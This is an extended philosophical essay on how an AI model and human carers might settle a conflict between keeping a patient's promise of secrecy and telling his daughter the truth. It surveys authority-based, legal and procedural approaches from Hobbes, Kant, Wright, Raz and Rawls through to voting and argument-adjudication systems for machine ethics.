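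Such a system would need a record that lasts beyond the conversation, and someone would have to check that it completed the tasks. Otherwise the system could keep breaking promises and just apologise each time. Some losses will also be beyond repair, such as the time a daughter loses if her father dies before she learns the truth. But the assistant can still warn the next patient who asks for secrecy, before it promises anything, that it may not be able to keep the secret if his family asks directly.

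## Giving one authority the final word

The day nurse and the night nurse may both be honest and kind, know the same facts, and still disagree about what to tell the daughter. What she hears then depends on who is on duty when she asks. The nurses could avoid this by agreeing to follow somebody else's decision, such as their clinic's ethics committee's. Philosophers since the Middle Ages have argued that people who share moral principles need somebody with the power to settle such disputes. They give different reasons, which affect how far people should obey a decision they think is wrong.

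### Hobbes's arbitrator

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compares disputes in general to a dispute over an account. Even a skilled accountant can add wrongly, and a total isn't correct merely because many people approve it. So when two people reach different totals, they must both accept an arbitrator's reasoning, or they will either come to blows or never settle the matter. People who demand that "right reason" decide usually mean their own reason. Hobbes compares them to a card player who, after trumps are chosen, keeps treating whichever suit he holds most of as trumps.

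In arithmetic the arbitrator can be wrong, since the account has a correct total whatever anyone decides. Hobbes is less clear about whether a judge can be wrong about morality. In the next chapter he writes that people call things good or evil according to what they want, and that nothing is good or evil in itself. He adds that where people disagree, the decision of a judge they have agreed to appoint becomes the rule. If that is all there is to good and evil, it is hard to see how the judge could be mistaken about the daughter.

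A later chapter, *Of Civil Laws*, does allow for mistakes. Hobbes uses "the law of nature" there to mean moral principles, such as equity and gratitude, that people can discover by reason. He thinks this law needs interpreters more than any other, because self-love or some other passion blinds almost everyone at times. The sovereign, the person or assembly that holds supreme power, appoints judges to interpret it, and their decisions bind the parties because the judges act on the sovereign's authority. Moral philosophers have no such authority, however true their opinions are, and Hobbes says the same of his own book.

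But a judge who decides a case wrongly and later sees a better answer must decide the next similar case differently. Hobbes gives the example of an innocent man who runs away because he fears corrupt judges. A court later acquits him but still takes his property because he fled. Hobbes calls this punishing the innocent, and he says that no number of such judgments could make this practice a correct reading of the law of nature.

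So a decision can bind people without being correct. If the ethics committee instructs staff to lie for patients like the father, Hobbes's argument gives the day nurse a reason to comply, but she can still believe that lying is wrong and try to change the committee's mind. The decision does not show that the daughter had no claim to the truth, so the assistant might still owe her an explanation afterwards. This fits Newey's reading of Hobbes in *Law, Crime, Punishment*, on which people can know what the law of nature requires before any political authority exists, but it lacks the force of law until one does.

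### What Locke and Aquinas add

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), wanted the judge to be impartial as well as have the final word. He thought people without a government lack a settled and known law, a known and impartial judge, and the power to carry out the judge's decisions. They can work out the law of nature by reason, but they favour themselves and their friends when they apply it. Perhaps the night nurse has sat with the frightened father for weeks, while the day nurse has got to know his daughter. Each may sincerely apply the principles they share and still favour the person she knows better.

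Locke used this point against absolute monarchs. If a king quarrels with a subject and also decides the quarrel, the subject has nobody to appeal to. The nurses would have a similar complaint about an ethics committee whose members feared the father might sue the clinic. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related problem about AI agents designed to obey the law. Such agents might also come to produce and enforce laws, and so shape the rules that govern them. By Locke's standard, they would then be judges in their own case.

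Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, argued that natural law leaves some questions for human law to settle, even when no one is mistaken or biased. In the *Summa Theologiae* he distinguishes two ways of deriving human laws from natural law. Some follow as conclusions, as "do not kill" follows from "harm nobody". Others are *determinations*, which fill in something the general principle leaves open. For example, natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished but does not fix the punishment. Aquinas compares the lawmaker to a builder, who knows in general what a house is but must decide the shape of a particular one.

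Part of the patient's case fits this description. Suppose everyone agreed that carers may conceal a diagnosis from close relatives for a while, to give the patient time to tell them himself. No principle determines whether "a while" means three days or three weeks, so somebody has to choose a number, and staff should then keep to it even though another number would have done as well. But the choice between lying and telling the truth is not obviously a detail of this kind. Aquinas thought that every lie is a sin, even one told to save somebody from danger, although he allowed people to conceal the truth by other means. He would not have let a lawmaker decide whether the assistant may lie.

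Aquinas also holds that unjust laws do not bind in conscience, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. This limit on authority is reasonable, but it brings back part of the original problem. If the day nurse believes an instruction to lie is unjust and the night nurse believes it is just, they disagree about whether the committee's decision binds them.

### Kant on why being right is not enough

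If people were wiser and less selfish, they would need Hobbes's arbitrator and Locke's judge less often. Kant's argument in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, applies even to people who always try to do what is right. Wright bases an account of machine ethics on it. The central passage (6:312) and those around it yield an argument in six steps:

1. Everybody has an equal right to freedom, which means independence from other people's choices, as far as that is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else.
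2. Reason alone does not determine what people's rights and duties towards one another are in every particular case, so even good people will disagree.
3. Each person has a right to do "what seems right and good" to them, without depending on anybody else's opinion.
4. If one of them forces the other to accept their reading, they make the other person subject to their choice, which contradicts step 1.
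5. A reading can bind both of them as equals only if it comes from a will that they share, in the form of public laws and courts.
6. So people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to live under such institutions.

Without a civil legal condition, Kant writes, there would be "no judge competent to render a verdict having rightful force". *The Postulate of Public Right* emphasises that Kant treats the need for this condition as a postulate of practical reason, not as a lesson from experience about how badly people behave.

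Step 4 contains the main idea. The night nurse may be correct that the promise matters more, but being correct doesn't entitle her to make her colleague act on it, because the day nurse has equal standing to judge. If an authority that represents them both made the decision, neither nurse would be imposing her own view on the other.

The argument is strongest where someone is going to use force, as when two neighbours claim the same strip of land and one of them puts up a fence. It is weaker for the assistant's answer to the daughter, which forces nobody to do anything. Kant says in the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right* (6:238) that telling people something untrue does not in itself violate their rights, because it is up to them whether to believe it. On this view, a lie would violate the daughter's rights only if it deprived her of something that was already hers.

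Kant judges whether a law is just by whether a whole people *could* agree to it, not merely by whether an authority made it. A law that gave one class the hereditary privilege of ruling would be unjust because a whole people could not agree to it. A law that let carers inform sons but not daughters would presumably fail for the same reason. But people could agree either to allow carers to lie for their patients or to forbid it, so the test leaves the assistant's question for the legislature to settle.

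Kant also restricts the purposes for which a government may decide. *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right* describes a government that treats its subjects as children and decides how they ought to be happy. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler means well. An ethics committee would act like such a government if it ordered disclosure because the father would be happier with his daughter beside him. It could still order disclosure on the ground that the daughter had a right to know.

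### Wright's rightful machines

Wright applies Kant's argument to machines that make decisions affecting people. Kant distinguished *duties of right*, which others may rightfully enforce, from *duties of virtue*, which they may not. A duty of right concerns only outward conduct. Someone who repays a debt only because they fear being sued has fulfilled a duty of right, although Kant would not count the act as virtuous. Wright calls machines that fulfil duties of right *rightful*, and argues that engineers should build them before they try to build virtuous ones.

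Wright gives several reasons. Public authorities specify legal duties more precisely than anybody can specify a duty to help others, so a machine needs less moral judgement to comply with them. A machine can also comply outwardly whether or not it can have motives. The most important reason is that people reasonably disagree about ethics, and a machine that acted on one group's ethical views would impose them on everyone else. She cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people said online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most preferred to spare more people rather than fewer, but they also generally preferred to spare those of higher social status. Wright thinks a car built to act on such preferences would be an immoral machine.

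The driver and footbridge cases described earlier show how this priority works. In polls, about 90% of people say the driver should steer towards the one person rather than the five, and about 90% say the bystander should not push the man. The philosopher Philippa Foot explained the difference by holding that duties not to harm people are more important than duties to help them. Wright thinks Foot's view is roughly correct but doesn't explain why duties not to harm should come first. On her account, public law has already settled the man's right not to be killed, and a person who pushes him replaces that settlement with private judgement.

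This differs from ranking prohibitions above requirements. Wright thinks saving a drowning child, when that is easy, takes priority over keeping a promise to meet somebody for lunch, even though keeping the promise is a strict ethical duty. It also differs from Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, because many perfect duties are not legally enforceable.

The driver's case is harder because the law seems to forbid both choices. Wright argues that staying on course can count as an act, rather than a mere failure to save five people, because it breaches the driver's legal duty to operate the vehicle safely. If the side track were empty and the driver still let the trolley hit the five, a murder charge would seem appropriate. By contrast, a person on the footbridge who could stop the trolley with a boulder but chose not to would break no general legal duty in most American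 states.

Foot thought that the trolley driver should obviously violate one person's rights rather than five people's. In her thesis, Wright doubts that this settles the legal question, because justice does not usually allow anyone to violate one person's rights for a greater good. Kant held that people may rightfully use force to stop a wrong, as in self-defence. But turning the trolley stops one wrong by committing another, and so does staying on course. Each act could justify force against the other, without end. Wright compares this with dividing zero by zero. Any number times zero is zero, so arithmetic gives no reason to choose one answer over another.

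Wright concludes that nobody can rightfully enforce either duty until a legislature, a court or some other public authority has resolved the dilemma. The authority must follow fair procedures and cannot decide irrationally, but otherwise, she writes, "It does not matter how it is resolved". A court cannot avoid the problem by refusing to hear such cases, because it would in effect be adopting a rule that drivers may choose as they like. She accepts that such a rule could be just if an authority adopted it openly.

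Different places may therefore resolve the same dilemma differently. In Wright's example, five people are crossing a motorway illegally and a self-driving car cannot brake in time. It can hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Some states impose strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays for deaths regardless of fault. There, the manufacturer would program the car to swerve, since one death costs less than five. Other states apply contributory negligence, under which victims who were partly to blame receive nothing. There, the manufacturer would owe nothing for the five, so it would program the car to drive on. Wright holds that each state may rightfully enforce its own rule.

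The general point about jurisdictions is plausible, but this example does not support it well. A legislature that adopts contributory negligence is deciding who pays for accidents. Its members may never have considered whether cars should drive into five people, and a company trying to reduce its costs makes that decision. Wright's argument requires a public authority to resolve the dilemma, so the authority should at least have considered it.

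Wright also encoded both trolley cases in the same kind of program she used for the self-defence example. The program contained a rule against murder and a rule permitting people to kill out of *necessity*, a defence for those who break the law to prevent something worse. For the footbridge, it returned one set of conclusions, which forbade pushing the man. For the driver, it returned three sets. All three forbade staying on course, but the first also forbade turning, the second permitted it, and in the third neither rule settled whether the driver could turn.

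This reflects uncertainty in American law. Courts have traditionally refused to accept necessity as a defence to killing, but Wisconsin lets it reduce a murder charge to manslaughter. The results also depend on what Wright entered. She supplied facts that could support a necessity defence for turning but none that could support one for staying on course, so the program could never permit the driver to go straight on, though that may be the right view of the case.

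### Which of the assistant's duties are legal

One of Wright's examples of a hard choice between strict duties is having to lie about a serious matter to avoid breaking an important promise. The assistant faces this choice, but her theory settles it only if exactly one of the two duties is a legal duty. A promise creates a legal duty if it meets the public criteria for a contract, which in common-law countries usually require each side to give something in return. The assistant's promise might qualify if the father pays for its services and the agreement covers his privacy. In many countries, the law also forbids health workers to disclose a diagnosis without the patient's consent.

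The assistant is less likely to have a legal duty to tell the daughter the truth, since it is not testifying. It could have one if a court had appointed her to make medical decisions for her father and the law entitled her to the facts.

| What the law covers | What follows on Wright's view |
|---|---|
| Neither the secret nor the daughter's question | Both duties are ethical, so the priority of right does not decide between them |
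| The secret, including revealing it by a refusal | The assistant must lie |
| The secret, but not revealing it by a refusal | The assistant must not say yes, but may lawfully lie or refuse |
| Only the daughter's right to the facts | The assistant must tell the truth |
| Both the secret and the daughter's right to the facts | A public authority must resolve the dilemma |

The third row is probably the most realistic where a confidentiality law applies. Such laws usually stop carers from disclosing information, and a carer can normally comply by saying that they do not discuss patients. But the father wanted his daughter not to find out, and she would find out from a refusal. A carer who refused to answer would obey the law and avoid lying but break the promise, while lying would keep it. The law would therefore leave the original conflict almost unchanged.

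In the second row, the assistant must tell a lie that Kant's ethics forbids. Wright's priority of right favours the law, but Kant qualifies the duty to obey. In the appendix to the *Doctrine of Right* (6:371), he tells people to obey the authority over them in whatever does not conflict with inner morality. If lying corrupts the liar, as he thought by the 1790s, an order to lie seems to conflict with inner morality. Wright allows that ethical reasons might in theory outweigh even a strict legal duty, though she doubts that Kant would ever have accepted this for perjury, the case she is discussing. But if an ethical reason can outweigh a legal duty, the assistant again has to judge whether the reason is strong enough.

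Where no law covers the conflict, the assistant needs some other way to decide. *Of Civil Laws* says that officials without written instructions from their sovereign should follow natural reason, which for a judge means deciding by equity and for an ambassador means doing whatever best serves the sovereign's interests. An assistant that saw itself as a judge between father and daughter would have to consider both of them fairly, while one that saw itself as the father's ambassador would be much more willing to lie.

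*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI can draw on legal principles as well as legal rules. AI assistants could follow the principles that govern human agents and trustees, who must act only within a defined scope, avoid conflicts of interest and ask for clarification when necessary. An assistant that guards the father's secrets and freely answers his daughter's questions about him has a conflict of interest. Under these principles, it should have raised the problem with the father when he asked for the promise. The principles are less useful once the daughter has asked, because there is no time to seek clarification.

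Wright allows that an ethical system might take over when a machine meets an unresolved conflict in the law. In the driver's case, she accepts minimising the number of people wronged as a fallback. That principle doesn't decide between the assistant's options, since each wrongs one person. A machine might instead try to follow the law's purpose, or "spirit", when its wording doesn't settle the matter. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a machine would need moral or social reasoning to identify that purpose, which brings back the disagreements that following the law was supposed to avoid. The objection seems right for the patient's case. The purpose of a confidentiality law might be to give patients control over who knows about their illness, which favours the lie, or only to stop staff from gossiping, which does not.

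### When an authority deserves obedience

Kant's argument concerns public institutions, so it does not show that anyone should obey a clinic's ethics committee. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that applies to authorities of any kind. An authority is normally legitimate if the people subject to it would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by trying to follow those reasons themselves. Raz called this the *normal justification thesis*. On this view, authority is a service to the people subject to it, and it can be legitimate for some people and some matters but not for others.

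Suppose that such conflicts have right answers, and that the assistant finds them in 70% of cases and the committee in 85%. If they err independently, then in 1,000 cases with two possible answers they will disagree 360 times. The committee will be right in 255 of those disagreements and the assistant in 105. If the assistant always obeys the committee, it will act rightly 850 times instead of 700.

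Raz adds that a legitimate decision *replaces* the reasons on which the authority based it. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides. Once the arbitrator has decided, the parties should not weigh the decision against those reasons again. If the assistant treated the committee's ruling as one more consideration in favour of honesty and then weighed everything again, it would count the committee's reasons twice. It would also sometimes override the committee, and so lose part of the benefit of having one.

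It is hard to know whether the committee gets 85% right, because its rulings on conflicts between truthfulness and promises can't be checked the way an accountant's totals can. If neither principle prevails in the patient's case, the committee cannot be better than the assistant at finding the right answer, because there isn't one. The committee might still pass Raz's test in another way. If all staff follow the same ruling, patients know in advance how far they can trust a promise of secrecy, and their families know how far they can trust a reassurance. People already have reasons to want this predictability, and nurses who each follow their own judgement cannot provide it.

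Robert Paul Wolff rejected the idea of giving one authority the final word in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argued that people have a primary duty to be autonomous, which means taking responsibility for deciding what they ought to do. An authority claims a right to be obeyed because it gave the order. An autonomous person may do what an authority commands, but never simply because it was commanded. On a sinking ship, for example, a passenger may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths. In Wolff's view, the passenger has made an independent decision that happens to match the order, and has not obeyed the captain.

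A defender of Raz can reply that people use their own judgement when they decide whether an authority passes his test. A nurse who knows that she becomes too attached to her patients may sensibly decide to let the committee settle such cases. Raz also accepts that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and he excludes these from his test. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. Whether to lie to someone's face might be another, since many people would think "the committee told me to" is a poor answer to give the daughter later.

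The objection is weaker for a machine. Wright points out that a machine has no autonomy to surrender if it cannot freely choose its principles. If a future machine could choose them, forcing an ethical code on it would violate its freedom, but forcing it to obey just laws might not, since others may rightfully enforce those laws against anyone. Wolff's point would still apply to the nurses and anyone else who told the machine to follow the committee, because they remain responsible for choosing that authority.

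### Rules that it makes sense to issue and to break

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, in *The Rule of Rules* (2001), begin with a community whose members, like the two nurses, share moral values but disagree about what these require in particular cases. Such people have good reason to appoint someone to make clear rules, because they will then make fewer mistakes, waste less effort on argument and find it easier to predict what others will do. But any rule simple enough to bring these benefits will give the wrong result in some cases.

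This produces what Alexander and Sherwin call *the gap*. Suppose the committee has ruled that staff must never lie to relatives, because staff who make their own exceptions lie too often. The committee has reason to want everyone to follow the rule without exception, even though it knows the rule will sometimes be wrong. One evening, the night nurse is convinced that the rule is wrong in the case before her. The rule's benefits come from people generally following it, and one careful exception will hardly reduce them. From her perspective, she has reason to break a rule that the committee had good reason to make, and both may be reasoning correctly.

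Raz answers that the rule has replaced her own reasons, so she should not reopen the question. Alexander and Sherwin doubt that anyone can rationally accept this while believing that the rule now requires the wrong act. The figures above show why both positions are attractive. The committee is wrong in 150 of the 1,000 cases, and the assistant would have been right in 105 of those. Someone who could identify those 105 should disobey in them. But the assistant will be just as confident in many of the 255 cases where it disagrees with the committee and the committee is right.

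Strong confidence might still be a useful signal. If the assistant were right in 95% of the cases where it felt completely certain, and the committee in only 85% of them, it would do better to override the committee in those cases. Raz separates large mistakes from clear ones. The total of a long column of figures can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, while a small error can be obvious, as when the total is a whole number but exactly one of the figures is not. He suggests that an authority's decision might not be binding when it is clearly mistaken, because people can recognise a clear mistake without reworking the whole problem. If the committee's ruling named the wrong patient, the assistant could safely ignore it. A ruling that gave too little weight to the father's fear would not be a clear mistake, because the assistant could detect it only by repeating the weighing that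 was the committee's job.

Punishment can make people follow a rule, but it gives them no reason to think that the act is right. A rule-maker could also pretend that the rule is never wrong, but using that pretence to enforce a rule against lying would itself be dishonest. Developers may be able to train a machine to follow the rule every time, whatever it concludes about the case. Its behaviour would no longer show the gap, but the rule would still be wrong as often as before, and the machine would follow it even where a nurse would break it.

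## Deciding by an agreed procedure

The day nurse might refuse a supervisor's instruction to lie but follow the same instruction from a committee that had heard the case for the father and the case for the daughter, excluded anyone with a stake in the result, and voted. She would be accepting the decision because of how the committee reached it. A procedure can also work without a committee. For example, the two nurses could toss a coin, or a program could apply a formula to a list of opinions.

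### Whether morality has procedures

As explained earlier, a procedural norm is about other norms, guides how people deal with them and leaves the outcome open. Herstein and Malcai describe three main types, which a clinic could use as follows:

- *Norms of deliberation* guide reasoning. The committee should ignore the possibility that the father might sue.
- *Norms of application* govern who applies a principle and in what manner. A nurse who has grown close to the father should let a colleague decide.
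- *Norms of formation* govern how people make new norms. A majority vote of the staff sets the clinic's policy.

One objection to the idea that morality contains procedural norms is that only institutions have procedures. Law has legislatures to make its norms and courts to apply them, and morality has neither. Herstein and Malcai reply that the definition of a procedural norm doesn't mention institutions, and that some procedural norms hold between two people. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Enoch. Somebody at work has spread malicious rumours about you. You pick a colleague at random, blame him and stop inviting him to lunch, and he turns out to be the culprit. Enoch thinks you still wronged him, because you blamed him without evidence. Similarly, a person who is free to end a relationship should sometimes hear their partner out first.

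These examples make it plausible that morality can require a fair hearing where no institution exists, but they don't provide a procedure that could settle the patient's case. The assistant cannot even hold a hearing that evening, because asking the daughter for her side would reveal the secret.

A more serious objection is that following a procedure can lead someone to do wrong. Herstein and Malcai imagine a hospital administrator who is supposed to follow the advice of an ethics committee, which then recommends an unethical clinical trial. The trial is wrong because of what it would do to the patients, and the committee's advice does not change that. But if the administrator followed the committee only when she agreed with it, she might as well decide alone.

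Herstein and Malcai answer that both norms give reasons, but other reasons can outweigh them. The advice is a reason for the trial, to be weighed against the danger. This gives a procedure less force than Raz gives a legitimate authority, since he holds that the authority's decision replaces the reasons behind it. If Herstein and Malcai are right, a day nurse who loses a vote gains a reason to lie to the daughter, but she must still weigh it against her original objection.

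### When following the procedure makes the result right

How much a result should count depends partly on whether there was a right answer to find. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

- *Perfect:* there is an independent standard for the right result, and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first, each can get at least what they regard as half.
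- *Imperfect:* there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and every system of trials makes mistakes.
- *Pure:* there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever it is. A lottery is the usual example.

Nobody has a perfect procedure for the patient's case. If the conflict has a right answer, the committee's vote is an imperfect procedure, and the nurses should ask how often it finds that answer. If each of three members is independently right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time, so the vote is more reliable than any one member. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time, and the vote would be less reliable than any one member.

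If neither principle prevails, there is no right answer to find, so the procedure can be judged only by its fairness. A coin toss might then do as well as a vote. Herstein and Malcai think that a lottery between two equally deserving people creates a new reason, because the winner now has a better claim. Yet few daughters would accept a coin toss as a reason for having lied to them. A lottery works best when the loser only goes without something. Here the loser is also lied to or has a promise broken, and if Owens is right, even a justified breach can wrong somebody.

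### Rawls's competent judges

Twenty years earlier, Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, had described a procedure for finding the principles themselves, which later inspired the Andersons' program. It has four steps:

1. Choose *competent judges*. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts, listen to reasons, allow for their own biases and be able to imagine each person's interest as if it were theirs.
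2. Collect their *considered judgements* about real conflicts. A judgement counts only if it follows a careful inquiry and the judge has nothing to gain or fear from it. The judge must also feel certain, other competent judges must agree, and the judge must not have reached the answer by consciously applying an ethical theory.
3. Look for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same judgements.
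4. Test the principles. Competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion, and the principles should settle cases that people find difficult. They should also be able to convince judges that some of their earlier judgements were mistaken.

Rawls does not define competence by a person's moral opinions. If only people who already accepted a principle counted as competent, their agreement would be no evidence for it.

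The nurses' judgements about the daughter fail at step 2. If a third of the judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest do not know, Rawls discards all their judgements, because he sees no reason to trust a judgement that competent people dispute. Anyone using the procedure therefore has to start from easier cases about lies and secrets, and look for a principle that also settles this one to nearly everyone's satisfaction. Rawls admits that nobody can know in advance whether such principles exist.

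Rawls's tentative principles do not settle the case either. One ranks claims by how much each person needs the good in question, which makes sense when several hungry people claim the same food. But the father claims secrecy and the daughter claims the truth, so they do not need the same good. For equal claims that cannot all be met, Rawls recommends an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as drawing cards.

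### Fair conditions when principles run out

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a procedure for conflicts that agreed principles leave open. They were interested in how insurers and public health systems decide which treatments to pay for. Most people agree that the sickest patients deserve some priority and that money should do as much good as possible. These principles do not determine how much benefit to others a health system should give up to help the sickest. Daniels and Sabin argued that a decision can still be legitimate if it meets four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*:

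- *Publicity:* the decision-makers publish their decisions and their reasons.
- *Relevance:* fair-minded people who want to cooperate can accept those reasons as relevant.
- *Appeals:* people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it when they learn something new.
- *Enforcement:* somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

A clinic could adopt these conditions for its policy on secrets. The relevance condition would stop it from favouring a father because he was a donor, but would not settle the disagreement between the two nurses, because fair-minded people can accept both their reasons as relevant.

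Publicity could have more effect, because it seems a neutral condition but can favour some answers over others. Lying for patients stops working if it is common and everyone knows about it, as the discussion of Kant's test showed. Policies of telling the truth or of refusing to discuss any patient's health would still work if everyone knew about them.

The appeals condition fits this conflict badly because the daughter cannot appeal against a lie she doesn't know about, whereas a patient can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for a drug.

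### Dividing confidence between moral theories

A machine cannot convene a committee each time somebody asks it a question, so it needs a procedure that a program can run quickly. One approach treats the conflict as uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. The assistant gives each theory a *credence*, a probability that expresses its confidence in the theory, and each theory scores the possible acts. Suppose it divides its confidence between a theory that puts truthfulness first and one that puts promises first:

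| | Credence | Score for the truth | Score for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness theory | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Promise theory | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 8 |

The *expected-value* rule multiplies each score by the credence in the theory and adds the results. Telling the truth scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and lying scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the assistant should lie. But if it follows the theory it finds most credible, it should tell the truth. Both rules are outcome-neutral, since neither mentions lies or promises, yet they lead to opposite actions from the same credences and scores.

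The argument for using expected value is that more may be at stake under a less likely theory. But the score of 20 shows higher stakes only if both theories use the same units, and nothing in either theory shows that they do. If a designer rescales the promise theory so that its highest score is also 10, lying gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the assistant should tell the truth. Lying has the higher expected value only if the promise theory's top score is above 15. Rescaling isn't neutral either, because when two theories disagree about two acts, giving both theories the same range always favors the act that the more credible theory recommends.

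Following the most credible theory avoids comparing different theories' units, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the truthfulness theory has two versions, one based on the liar's character and one on the listener's rights, and the assistant gives each a credence of 0.3. The promise theory is then the most credible, at 0.4, so under this rule the assistant should lie, even though its credence that it should tell the truth is still 0.6.

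Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, define an expected-value rule that covers uncertainty about facts as well as theories. For instance, the promise theory might give lying its 20 points only if the truth would harm the father, and no points otherwise. If the chance of harm is even, lying gets 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4, and telling the truth scores higher, with 6. The father's doctor might be able to improve the estimate of harm, but could not say how many points a broken promise is worth.

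Absolute prohibitions cause a further problem. If a designer expressed Kant's ban on lying as an infinite penalty, the assistant would tell the truth however little confidence it had in Kant's theory.

### Voting on reasons and voting on results

A vote requires no scores, but it can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three judges agree that the assistant should lie only if the promise binds and a binding promise licenses the lie. They then vote on each point:

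| | Does the promise bind? | Does a binding promise license the lie? | Should the assistant lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but each reason for lying is accepted by a majority, and a different majority rejects the lie. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. If the judges vote on the reasons, the assistant lies, although only one judge thinks it should. If they vote on the result, the assistant tells the truth, but the judges cannot give the daughter or her father a consistent explanation that a majority accepts. A committee that has to publish its reasons, as Daniels and Sabin recommend, may therefore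 prefer to vote on the reasons.

In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can at once accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all the judges equal influence, treat every question in the same way, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers. Voting only on the reasons avoids the problem by treating the questions differently, since the judges' opinions on the final question no longer count directly.

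### Asking the public

The Moral Machine, the online survey about self-driving cars that Wright criticised, collected about 40 million responses to more than 26 million distinct dilemmas between June 2016 and December 2018. Most respondents were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose using public opinion to break ties when experts cannot agree. They cite a German committee whose guidelines for automated vehicles were firm on uncontroversial matters, such as a ban on distinctions by age or sex, but vague about how to balance a driver's safety against other people's. Experts would choose the relevant features, researchers would write dilemmas that vary them, and the public would vote on each dilemma. A program would then learn a general rule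 from the majority's choices, as the Andersons' earlier program learned from ethicists.

Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 responses from roughly 1,200 people. The dilemmas varied the number, sex and age of the people in danger, and whether they were crossing the road legally. In all 16, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, even when that meant killing more people. They then applied the learned rule to a new case with three options. Under that rule, the car would swerve into two people crossing illegally to avoid hitting one woman crossing legally.

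A rule based only on legality would fit all 16 votes. The rule the program learned for guiding machines also sets conditions on how many women, men and children an action spares, although the German guidelines forbid such distinctions. Both rules fit the votes, so the choice between them came from the learning method rather than the public.

Awad and colleagues warn that majorities can oppress minorities, that the respondents do not represent the population, and that the experts' choice of features can strongly influence the result. They also learn the rule from the combined votes, which creates a difficulty like the discursive dilemma. Suppose researchers asked the public about the eight versions of the patient's case described earlier, which differ in facts such as whether the illness is hereditary. A different majority might form on each version, and the program could learn a rule that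 none of the voters accepts.

### Machines that compare arguments

Votes record what people conclude but not why. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposed a system that looks for moral agreements among *stakeholders*, the people and organisations with an interest in a machine's decision, by comparing their norms and arguments. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that a machine may have to act too quickly to consult them. Jiminy therefore stores a symbolic version of each stakeholder's norms, from which a software avatar argues on that stakeholder's behalf. It has three ways to resolve a dilemma:

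1. It examines how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another, which may be enough.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, in case their combined expertise provides an answer.
3. If both of these fail, it uses rules that depend on the context to decide which stakeholder takes precedence.

In the patient's case, the father's avatar would argue for the lie and the daughter's for the truth. Each argument attacks the other, so neither prevails. An avatar for the clinic might then argue that carers have no power to promise to keep a secret if keeping it would require a lie. If nothing defeats that argument, it defeats the father's, and the daughter's prevails.

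The second step could help if the father's norms allowed his daughter to learn about risks to her own health, and the clinic's avatar contributed the fact that the illness was hereditary. Together, the norm and the fact would support telling her, though neither would alone. If the first two steps fail, the third decides by ranking the father and the daughter, so whoever wrote the ranking has determined the outcome.

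In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola designed a program that adjudicates between contradictory reports from other machines. In their scenario, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. Drones and a wall-penetrating radar report on whether terrorists or civilians are inside, and one of the drones is faulty.

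The adjudicator can believe a claim at four levels of strength:

1. At least one other agent believes the claim.
2. It is more reasonable to believe the claim than to suspend judgement.
3. It is more reasonable to believe the claim than to deny it.
4. Every agent believes the claim.

Other things being equal, the adjudicator treats a claim as more reasonable when more agents believe it.

The adjudicator then applies an ethical principle that its designers chose, in this scenario the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine permits an act with bad effects only if the act is not wrong in itself and the good it does sufficiently outweighs the bad. The agent must also intend only the good effects and not use the bad ones as a means to them. The machines' reports concern only the balance of good and bad, so better evidence could settle whether the squad may destroy the building.

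Better evidence would help the assistant less. The daughter's false belief is both a bad effect of the lie and the means of keeping the secret, so the doctrine forbids the lie whatever the doctors report. It permits telling the truth if the benefits are large enough and breaking a promise is not wrong in itself, which the night nurse might dispute. Bringsjord and colleagues emphasise that their framework can work with any ethical theory, so somebody has to choose the theory before the adjudicator can start, and the nurses disagree about which one to choose.

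### Choosing the rule is a moral choice

Developers may turn to votes or public preferences to avoid taking sides in ethics. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice into the design of the procedure, where it is harder to see. Somebody still has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and which rule should combine them.

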